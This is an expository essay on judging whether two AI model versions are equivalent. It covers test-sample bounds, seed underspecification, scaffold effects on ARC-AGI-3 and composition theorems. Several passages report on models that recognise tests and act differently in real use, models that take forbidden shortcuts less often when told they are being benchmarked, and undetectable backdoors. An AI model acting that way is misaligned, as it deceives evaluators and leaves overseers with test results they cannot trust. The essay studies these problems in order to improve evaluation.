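Suppose version 1.1 of a model gives the same replies as version 1.0 except when a prompt mentions grains, an old unit for drug doses equal to about 65 milligrams. Version 1.0 converts these doses correctly, and version 1.1 always gets them wrong. Only one in 10,000 of the developer's test prompts mentions grains. But one customer is a hospital digitising old records, and a fifth of its requests mention grains.

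We write ε for the probability that a random test prompt falls in the set where the versions differ, and δ for the same probability in use. Here ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.2. (This ε describes the prompts, whereas the ε in the definition of equivalence was a tolerance.)

### How many random prompts a tester needs

The probability that m independent random prompts all miss the set is (1 − ε)^m. For 1,000 prompts this is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905, so the tester has a 9.5% chance of seeing the difference.

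| Random test prompts | Chance that at least one mentions grains |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

These chances are also distinguishing advantages, because a single prompt about grains is enough to identify the version. The advantage is 0.095 for a thousand test prompts, 0.2 for one request from the hospital, and 0.89 for ten.

The calculation assumes that the tester compares the two versions' replies to each prompt. A tester who compares only total scores needs far more prompts. If both versions answer about 80% of the test prompts correctly, the mistakes with grains lower version 1.1's score by 0.01 percentage points. To detect that difference reliably from two separate random samples, the tester would need roughly 350 million prompts per version.

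By the same formula, if the versions differed at a rate above about 3/m, a tester using m prompts would have at least a 95% chance of finding a difference. Finding none in a thousand prompts therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in the example.

Even large tests can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool. If those tasks were a random sample of use, the simulation would have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 18,000 tasks. It would more likely than not miss one that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. A service handling ten million tasks a day would produce that rarer behaviour about 100 times. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish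 reliability across settings".

### Two bounds on the error of a risk estimate

A tester may also want to estimate how much harm a model will do in use. Srivastava's preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026) derives lower bounds on the error of any such estimate when the tester sees only the model's outputs.

Each reply has a loss between 0 and 1. In our example, a wrong dose has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. L is the average loss inside the set minus the average loss outside it, so here L = 1. The risk in use is the average loss over all requests in use, which is 0 for version 1.0 and δL = 0.2 for version 1.1. The tester has one of the two versions, doesn't know which, and has no sample of real requests.

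The first bound is for a passive tester, who draws m prompts at random from the test distribution. For at least one of the two versions, the expected error of the estimate satisfies:

> expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With δ = 0.2, L = 1, m = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, this is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. The proof has four steps:

1. The versions give the same reply outside the set, so the total variation distance between them on one random test prompt is at most ε.
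2. On m independent prompts, the distance is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m.
3. The two risks in use differ by at least δL, so an estimate that is closer to the wrong one is off by at least δL/2.
4. If a fair coin decides which version the tester gets, the estimate is closer to the wrong risk with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. Multiplying this by δL/2 gives the bound.

The argument is sound, but it understates the tester's error because it counts every estimate on the correct side as perfect. In our example, the best strategy is to estimate 0.2 after seeing a mistake with grains and about 0.095 otherwise. Its expected error is about 0.095 for either version, roughly twice the bound.

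An adaptive tester can choose any prompt, including one suggested by earlier replies. For this tester, Srivastava obtains a different bound:

> expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε, L and m, this bound is 0.000025 × 0.9 = 0.0000225, about 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It is too small to rule out an adaptive tester that estimates the risk almost perfectly.

The bound contains ε instead of δ because Srivastava puts each possible input in the hidden set at random, with probability ε. No prompt is therefore more likely than another to find the set, and m prompts find it with probability at most mε. But a set chosen this way is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The set in our example is common at the hospital because it has a pattern, and an adaptive tester who thought of asking about old units would find the mistake in a few prompts.

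The adaptive bound also requires use to be spread over many more inputs than the tester can try, a condition omitted from the proof. If the hospital only ever sent 500 different prompts, a tester who happened to send all of them would know the risk exactly.

In a separate theorem, Srivastava makes the much stronger claim that adaptive testers can fail even if every request in use falls in the set (δ = 1). The theorem relies on the cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. It also requires that whoever supplies the requests in use holds the key, and that the tester can't compute the function at all. It therefore applies to deliberate concealment, not to an accident like the one with grains. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

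Other parts of the preprint need correction. One extension of the adaptive bound gives 0 in the case where it should match the original theorem, and a proof about inspecting a model's internals still includes a calculation that Srivastava abandoned halfway. The passive bound doesn't depend on either.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can tell certain altered classifiers from normally trained ones. This older theorem gives firmer support to the idea that models can differ in ways testers don't detect.

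### Models that differ only in their random seed

Two models can also agree in testing and differ elsewhere without anyone intending it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed this for image classifiers, medical models and an early language model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples that developers take from the same source as the training data and set aside for testing.

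In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger image collection, with different seeds and starting values. They then tested all the copies on distorted versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

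| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones. The larger classifier did better on every test, but its copies still varied, and on images with changed contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

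The ResNet-50 copies looked equivalent on ordinary images only because they were compared by overall score. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. A tester who compared labels image by image would have told the copies apart without a stress test.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared the predicted probabilities of disease with how often patients actually had it. The two copies' results were nearly the same for the four familiar types of camera but clearly different for the new one. The standard test set contained no photographs from the new camera,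 so ε was 0, and the formula (1 − ε)^m gives a 100% chance of missing the difference however large m is.

The researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the fine-tuned models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

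These models are old, and each did one narrow task, so the figures don't apply to current language models. But the results show that identical training data, code and scores are weak evidence that two models will behave alike in untested conditions.

### Models that recognise tests

Current language models can often tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, testers can observe its other behaviour only on prompts that it mistakes for real use. Here, ε is the share of test prompts that the model fails to recognise, and δ is the share of real requests that it correctly takes to be real. As the model gets better at telling tests from real use, ε falls and δ rises. Adding prompts of a kind that the model always recognises doesn't help testers observe its other behaviour.

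In a November 2026 study of six models, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

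At rates like these, testers are unlikely to miss a common problem but may badly misjudge how often it occurs. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 10% of real requests for tests, and misbehaves whenever it thinks a situation is real. It then misbehaves on 20% of tests and 90% of real requests, so ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. A tester with 1,000 prompts would see about 200 cases of misbehaviour, but would estimate the rate in use at 20% instead of 90%.

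All six models instead respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. What a model thought the test was about seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Infobae notes that the researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

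### What the recognition rates measure

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of this recognition in six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an evaluator, and recorded the average difference in the model's activations. They then used this difference to sort real conversations from benchmark questions.

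The AUROC here is the probability that the signal ranks a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 in the best layer of each of the six models, but no model showed signs of recognising a test in more than 6.1% of its outputs, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous. The strength of the internal signal was also a poor predictor of which prompts would produce such a sign. Counting these signs is therefore a poor way to measure recognition, although the internal signal may partly reflect the difference in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

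Another approach is to ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or served a practical need. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could work poorly for another.

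The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models. But the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. For two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a transcript as a test when asked about the motivation behind it, but usually did when asked where the same transcript came from.

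Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. They also did not measure whether models act on what they notice. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether models recognise tests and, at the same time, how this affects them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts,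 against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much. The figures therefore can't be used to correct a test result.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Experiments that alter a model's awareness of tests have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. In some, changing a model's internal states shifted how safely it behaved, but the direction and size of the shift varied between models. In another, adding statements about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on its answers. Knowing how often a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to tell how far its test results differ from its behaviour in use.

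Evaluation awareness can also distort a comparison between two versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to take a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Share of runs with a shortcut | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Difference |
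|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts in both conditions, so it would pass a "no worse than" comparison with Fable 5.1 in either one. But a tester who used only prompts with the extra line would report twice the improvement found without it, and would put Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts at 7% instead of 34%. peralice calls the result tentative. It comes from a single task, with a line chosen because it seemed the most revealing, and telling a model that it is being tested may not have the same effect as letting it work that out.

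## How scaffolds and tools change the comparison between models

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes the test, reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The model receives a text version of the screen, chooses an action and receives the next screen. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model has to explore each game, infer its goal, learn how it responds and plan a sequence of moves. The games require no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median number taken by the people who completed that level.

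### Who manages the model's memory

A model's weights don't change during a game, so its only information about the current game is what the scaffold sends with each call. A game can last for hundreds of screens, so there has to be some way to select what to keep.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model selects what information to carry forward and must write it down in visible notes. Astra invented a compact shorthand for these notes, which recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans.

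The Provider Adapter harness instead uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between calls, in a form ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation to fit the space available.

OpenAI had argued for these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again after each one. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With both features on, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran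 this experiment on its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also suggest that the features help.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies because it gives every company's model the same interface. It also says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its products use, since these are closer to what customers get.

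The same harness can suit one model better than another. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features that Anthropic's had. If it had, two models could run in the same harness but differ in how much of their earlier work they could use.

### One model at six settings

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table shows each run's score, with its cost in brackets.

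| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

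The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the Provider Adapter wins by a wide margin at every level.

The bottom row suggests that preserving private reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference. If "none" turns that reasoning off, there is nothing to preserve, yet the score still rises by 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the harnesses handle the history, must then account for much of the gain. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps at low effort some of its reasoning was private and got lost, while at "none" it put more into its notes.

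Astra at low effort and Astra at max effort have the same weights, but customers choose between them and they may behave differently, so we can compare them as we would two models. Their scores differ by 45.2 points in the Standard harness and by 0.6 points in the Provider Adapter. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter would call them nearly equivalent.

This is consistent with the rule that enlarging a context class never makes distinguishable models equivalent, because switching from one harness to the other replaces the context instead of adding one.

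The near-tie may also have occurred because the games are too easy. When almost every score is close to 100%, the scores reveal little about the remaining differences. Recording other measures, such as cost, can show how two settings differ even where their scores agree. The run at low effort, for example, cost about $4,000 more than the one at max effort.

### How often the order reverses

The six effort settings form 15 pairs. Eleven pairs have the same order in both harnesses, one is tied in the Provider Adapter, and three reverse. In the reversed pairs, "high" overtakes "max" and "xhigh", and "low" overtakes "none".

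These reversals are weak evidence. ARC Prize uses a single run under its testing policy, so the results don't show how much a score would vary between runs. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Semi-Private set, the games ARC Prize keeps for official tests, had 55 games when it tested Claude Opus 4.8. If each game counts equally, one game is worth 1.8 points, and all three reversals involve gaps of 1.5 points or less in the Provider Adapter.

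If we treat the 55 games as a random sample of similar ones, with scores between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.627, the standard error of the average is at most √(0.627 × 0.373 / 55), or about 6.5 percentage points. The 3.4-point gap between max and xhigh in the Standard harness is therefore too small to interpret. The 45.2-point gap between max and low is more than five times its standard error, even if we ignore that both settings played the same games.

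### Two models that separate when they have to act

Two different models can also agree when each answers in a single reply and separate when they have to take many steps. ARC-AGI-1, an older test from ARC Prize, gives a model a puzzle and asks for one finished answer, with no scaffold or tools. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, one answer per puzzle | ARC-AGI-3, many actions per game |
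|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 30.2% |

These two models would have looked equal in a comparison based on ARC-AGI-1. In the interactive games, Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as the other model, even though ARC Prize tested it there only at high effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was too short to test more effort levels. Opus 5 also scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at high effort, so a change of effort can't explain the difference between its two scores.

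The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the games differ from the puzzles in more than the number of steps. Given the dispute about OpenAI's interface, it's also unclear how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

Newer models show an even larger split. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6%. ARC Prize was using two harnesses by the time it tested these models, so part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may come from a difference between harnesses.

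### Changing the model and the scaffold together

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the 99.9% score without naming the harness. Many news reports compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and acknowledged that the outlet had made the same comparison.

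The difference of 92.1 points combines two changes. If we change the model first and the scaffold second, it splits like this:

> 99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

The new model accounts for 54.9 points, and the new scaffold, together with the change from max to high effort, accounts for 37.2. The split can depend on which change comes first. On the public games, the new scaffold and effort settings raised Sol's score to about 38%. If they had raised its official score to the same level, changing the settings first would have added about 30 points and then changing the model another 62.

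A mismatch can also appear to reverse the order of two models. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol beat Opus 5, 38.3% to 30.2%. But Sol's score came from OpenAI's scaffold on the public games, while Opus 5's came from the official harness on the Semi-Private games. Opus 5 led by 22 points when both models were tested in the official harness on the Semi-Private games.

The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building scaffolds, later claimed that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in their own harness. This is a vendor's figure, and outside teams ordinarily have access only to the public games. If the figure is accurate, Opus 5's official score was far below what the same weights could do. Comparing Opus 5 with Sol would still require running Sol in the Strands harness on the same games.

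Readers could make the same mistake with ARC Prize's own list of results, which puts GPT-6's headline score of 99.95% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%. GPT-6's score is far above anything Astra reached in the Standard harness. By November 2026, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol all had headline scores between 96% and 100%. Astra's near-tie at low and max effort is a reason not to conclude from these scores that the five models are equivalent.

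### Running code, browsing and acting

ARC Prize leaves tools off by default, but it also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that let the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to navigate, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. Its human testers had no code interpreter, so it considers these runs a different test from the one the humans took.

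Code execution can reveal a difference between models whose first drafts work equally often. Suppose models A and B each write a working script on the first try 60% of the time. When shown the error message, A repairs half of its failures on each retry, and B never repairs any. With three retries, A succeeds in 95% of cases (1 − 0.4 × 0.5³) and B in 60%. A tester who records success would find a distinguishing advantage of 0 on the first draft and 0.35 after the retries. A fixed list of prompts can't easily reproduce this, because the error message depends on the script the model wrote.

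Some behavior can be observed only when the model has tools. ARC Prize reports seeing no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which its programs ran. Testers can't check for this in the Standard harness, where Astra has no sandbox. They could ask a model in plain text whether it would try to escape, but its answer may differ from what it would do.

Tools can also hide differences. If two models differ only in arithmetic and both use a calculator for every sum, they will give the same answers. The testers then have to decide whether customers will always have the calculator. If they won't, the comparison without it still matters.

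ARC Prize keeps web search off because a model could leak the Semi-Private games to the internet. Later models might then learn the games before taking the test, and their scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. Comparing how models browse therefore requires tasks that can be leaked without harm, or new tasks for each comparison.

When a model can act on live systems, such as email accounts or company servers, each run may be expensive or risky, so testers may have few runs to compare. Suppose version 1.1 sends an unauthorised email in 3 of 20 runs and version 1.0 in none of 20. If both versions had the same underlying rate and three of the 40 runs produced such an email, all three would come from the same version about 23% of the time. The result is a good reason to run more tests, but it doesn't establish that version 1.1 is worse. Pooling runs across several models doesn't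 help, because the comparison depends on the number of runs for each version.

### Limits on tokens, time and money

A scaffold also determines when a model has to stop. Two otherwise identical scaffolds with different limits are different contexts, and a low limit can hide a difference that a higher one reveals. Suppose testers want to know how often a model can break into a practice server:

| Limit per attempt | Version 1.0 succeeds | Version 1.1 succeeds |
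|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | 3% |
| $10 | 6% | 20% |

Version 1.1 passes a "no worse than" comparison with a limit of $1, but fails by 14 percentage points when the limit is $10. An attacker who can afford $10 would find the new version much more useful.

If testers record when each task is completed during a single long run, they can work out which tasks the model would have finished under smaller limits, such as $1, $2 or $5. This works only if the model isn't told its limit, since a model told that its limit is low may take a different approach.

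ARC Prize's stated limit for a run on the Semi-Private games is $10,000, or about $182 for each of the 55 games. Opus 4.8 exceeded it, and ARC Prize said it would introduce a firm limit for each game. All twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $10,000, and the best one in the Standard harness averaged about $475 per game. Astra's scores could have been lower if ARC Prize had enforced the limit, so comparing them with those of a model that had to stop at $10,000 would be unfair.

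Runs that cost more do not always make more progress. Astra's run at max effort was the cheapest of the six in the Standard harness. In the Provider Adapter, every run cost less than the cheapest Standard run and scored higher. Among the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. A token limit could therefore hurt a model's score more in one scaffold than in another.

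The unit of the limit also matters. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, so if a company halved its prices, the same dollar limit would allow twice as many tokens. A token limit doesn't depend on prices, but models divide text into tokens differently. How much a model can do within a time limit depends on how busy the servers are. For two versions of one model that share a tokenizer, a token limit is probably the easiest to hold constant.

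### Is the comparison still between models?

One objection to testing models with scaffolds is that a scaffold can contribute skill, so the test compares whole systems rather than models. A harness written for a particular game may contain a strategy devised by its programmers, which the model only carries out. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% in an environment the builders knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the harness builders' work.

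That is true, but testers can still compare the models. If they put both models in the same scaffold with the same tools, limits and tasks, both have access to any strategy programmed into the scaffold. Any difference in scores that exceeds chance must then come from the models. The scaffold raises or lowers both scores and may change the size of the gap, but it can't create a gap between identical models.

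But the result applies only to that scaffold. A scaffold that follows a fixed script and ignores the model's replies would give any two models the same score. One that suits the way an older model works may make a better model look worse. The effect can be large. Two of Astra's effort levels scored 45.2 points apart in one harness and 0.6 points apart in the other.

Keeping the scaffold fixed also requires keeping the software fixed. If every company may use its own memory features, their models run in different contexts, even though the same rule applies to everyone. This gives ARC Prize a good reason to prefer the Standard harness when it compares OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. This difference matters less when OpenAI compares two versions of its own model, because it can run both with the same features.

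Even a standard scaffold can change over time. ARC Prize rewrote the harness's default prompt around the time it tested Opus 4.8, so that the prompt explicitly invited models to carry information forward. Scores from before and after such a change come from different contexts, so a tester comparing a new model version with an old one should rerun the old one.

Developers often update the model and its scaffold together. To separate the effects, they then need four runs, one for each combination of model and scaffold. If both models cost as much to run as Astra at max effort, the four runs would cost about $87,000. Two runs would be enough to compare the old product with the new one, but they wouldn't show whether the new model is safe in the old scaffold, which some customers may still be using.

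## Whether equivalence survives inside a larger system

Companies build one model into many products, and comparing a new version with the old one in every product takes a lot of work. A reviewer would rather compare the two once and let each customer swap in the new version. This is safe if the equivalence is a congruence, which means that equivalent parts stay interchangeable inside any larger system. In symbols, M1 ~ M2 must imply D[M1] ~ D[M2] for every system D, where D[M] is D with model M inside it.

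Equivalence over all contexts is a congruence by construction, meaning that equivalent models remain equivalent inside any larger system. Suppose no context distinguishes M1 from M2, and we put each into a larger system D. If some context c distinguished D[M1] from D[M2], then c and D together would form a context that distinguishes M1 from M2, contradicting our assumption. The argument also works with a tolerance of ε, because c and D together count as one context.

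The argument requires a class of contexts that is closed under nesting, meaning that placing one of its contexts around another gives a context that is also in the class. A list of two hundred prompts isn't closed, because a system may rewrite a listed prompt into an unlisted one before passing it to the model. A class defined by a limit on calls may not be closed either. If each context can call the model at most 100 times, a tester who puts ten questions to a system that makes 50 calls per question exceeds the limit, since the combination makes 500 calls. Cryptographers avoid this problem by limiting contexts to polynomial time, since a polynomial number of polynomial-time steps still takes polynomial time.

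Even without closure, a narrow set of tests can sometimes be enough to establish equivalence in all contexts, as Milner's context lemma showed for PCF. But Milner also found that two interacting programs can be equivalent under a natural definition and stop being equivalent after the same simple addition to each.

### Milner's silent step

Milner's notation CCS describes a process by the actions it offers. The process a offers the action a and then stops. The process τ.a first takes a silent step τ (tau), which nobody outside can see, and then offers a. *Unique Solutions of Contractions, CCS, and their HOL Formalisation* (2018) defines two processes as weakly bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, with extra silent steps if necessary, and the processes they reach are again weakly bisimilar. A process may match a silent step by doing nothing.

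The processes a and τ.a meet this condition:

1. If τ.a takes its silent step, it becomes a. The other process does nothing, so both are now a.
2. If the process a performs its action, τ.a takes its silent step and then performs the same action. Both have now stopped.

Adding the alternative b to a and τ.a gives a + b and τ.a + b. Each process can take either branch, but its first step rules out the other.

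1. The process τ.a + b takes its silent step. It becomes a and can no longer do b.
2. The process a + b has no silent step, so it can only do nothing and remain a + b.
3. It can still perform b, which the other process can't match.

The extended processes are therefore not weakly bisimilar, although we made the same addition to two processes that were.

The process a is like a vending machine with one lit button, for tea. The process τ.a is like a machine that whirs briefly and then lights its tea button. A customer who wants tea gets it from either one. If the manufacturer adds coffee to both, the first machine keeps both buttons lit until the customer chooses. The second starts with only coffee lit, but at any moment it may whir, switch coffee off and light tea instead. A customer who wants coffee always gets it from the first machine, but not always from the second.

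Purchase records might not reveal this kind of difference. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) describes a related pair of machines that take a coin first. One then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while the other selects the drink when it accepts the coin. Both can produce the records "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but only the first still offers both drinks after the coin. A tester therefore has to record which requests the machine would refuse as well as what it sold.

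A language model could behave like the machine that whirs. Suppose version 1.0 reads the list of available tools before choosing one, while version 1.1 decides to send an email before reading the list. If email is the only tool, both send an email. If the developer adds a calendar, version 1.0 uses the calendar when a request calls for it, but version 1.1 still sends an email.

Milner repaired the equivalence by making it stricter about the first step only. In rooted bisimilarity, if one process starts with a silent step, the other must take at least one silent step too, so a and τ.a no longer match. Later delays still don't matter, so c.a and c.τ.a remain equivalent. *A Formalization of Unique Solutions of Equations in Process Algebra* (2017) also defines a congruence directly, by requiring weak bisimilarity in every context. The two definitions give the same pairs, because rooted bisimilarity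 is the coarsest congruence contained in weak bisimilarity. Rooted bisimilarity therefore rejects a weakly bisimilar pair only if some larger system would distinguish the two processes, and this can be determined by checking their first steps instead of searching through all contexts.

Other equivalences need the same repair. *Branching Bisimilarity for Processes with Time-outs* (2024) uses a, τ.a and b to show that branching bisimilarity, a stricter relation, also fails when b is added. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) applies the repair to processes whose steps take random amounts of time.

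### Universal composability

Cryptographers have a similar problem, because a protocol that is secure by itself may be insecure when it shares a network with others. In *Universally Composable Security*, Canetti (2001) defined security strictly so that a secure protocol would remain secure inside larger systems. The definition compares the protocol with an ideal process, in which the parties hand their inputs to a trusted party that computes the results and returns them. An adversary attacks the real protocol, and a simulator plays the adversary's part in the ideal process.

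A program called the environment represents everything else: the users, the other protocols and their attackers. It supplies inputs, reads outputs and can exchange messages with the adversary at any time. At the end it guesses whether it interacted with the real protocol or the ideal process. The protocol is secure if, for every adversary, there is a simulator such that no environment can tell the two apart with more than negligible probability.

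Canetti's composition theorem then allows a designer to replace the ideal process with the real protocol inside any larger protocol. The reasoning resembles the argument for congruence. An environment can act as the larger protocol, so the definition already covers that case.

Letting the environment interact throughout the run matters. An earlier definition, in which the environment only supplied inputs before the run and collected outputs after it, guaranteed secure composition only if no two protocols ran at the same time. According to Canetti, some natural protocols meet that definition but become insecure when an attacker coordinates an attack on just two simultaneous copies.

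The theorem assumes that the environment, the adversary and the simulator have limited computing power, and that the copies of the protocol run independently. Canetti leaves copies that share state, such as a common key, to other work. The theorem also requires a proof that covers every environment.

### A composition theorem with a hidden condition

Cryptographers relied on another composition theorem for several years before anyone noticed that it didn't cover some of the systems they applied it to. The theorem concerns hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string. Security proofs often replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random string for each new input.

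Real hash functions apply a smaller component repeatedly. A hash function is indifferentiable from a random oracle if a distinguisher can't tell whether it is querying the real hash function and its component or a random oracle and a simulator that imitates the component. Maurer, Renner and Holenstein proved that replacing a random oracle with such a hash function raises an attacker's chance of success by at most the distinguisher's advantage. Cryptographers assumed this held for any system.

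Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton (2011), in *Careful with Composition*, found a counterexample in which a client checks that a server is still storing a file:

1. The client gives the server the file M.
2. Later, the client sends a random challenge C, and the server must return the hash of M followed by C.
3. The client computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two.

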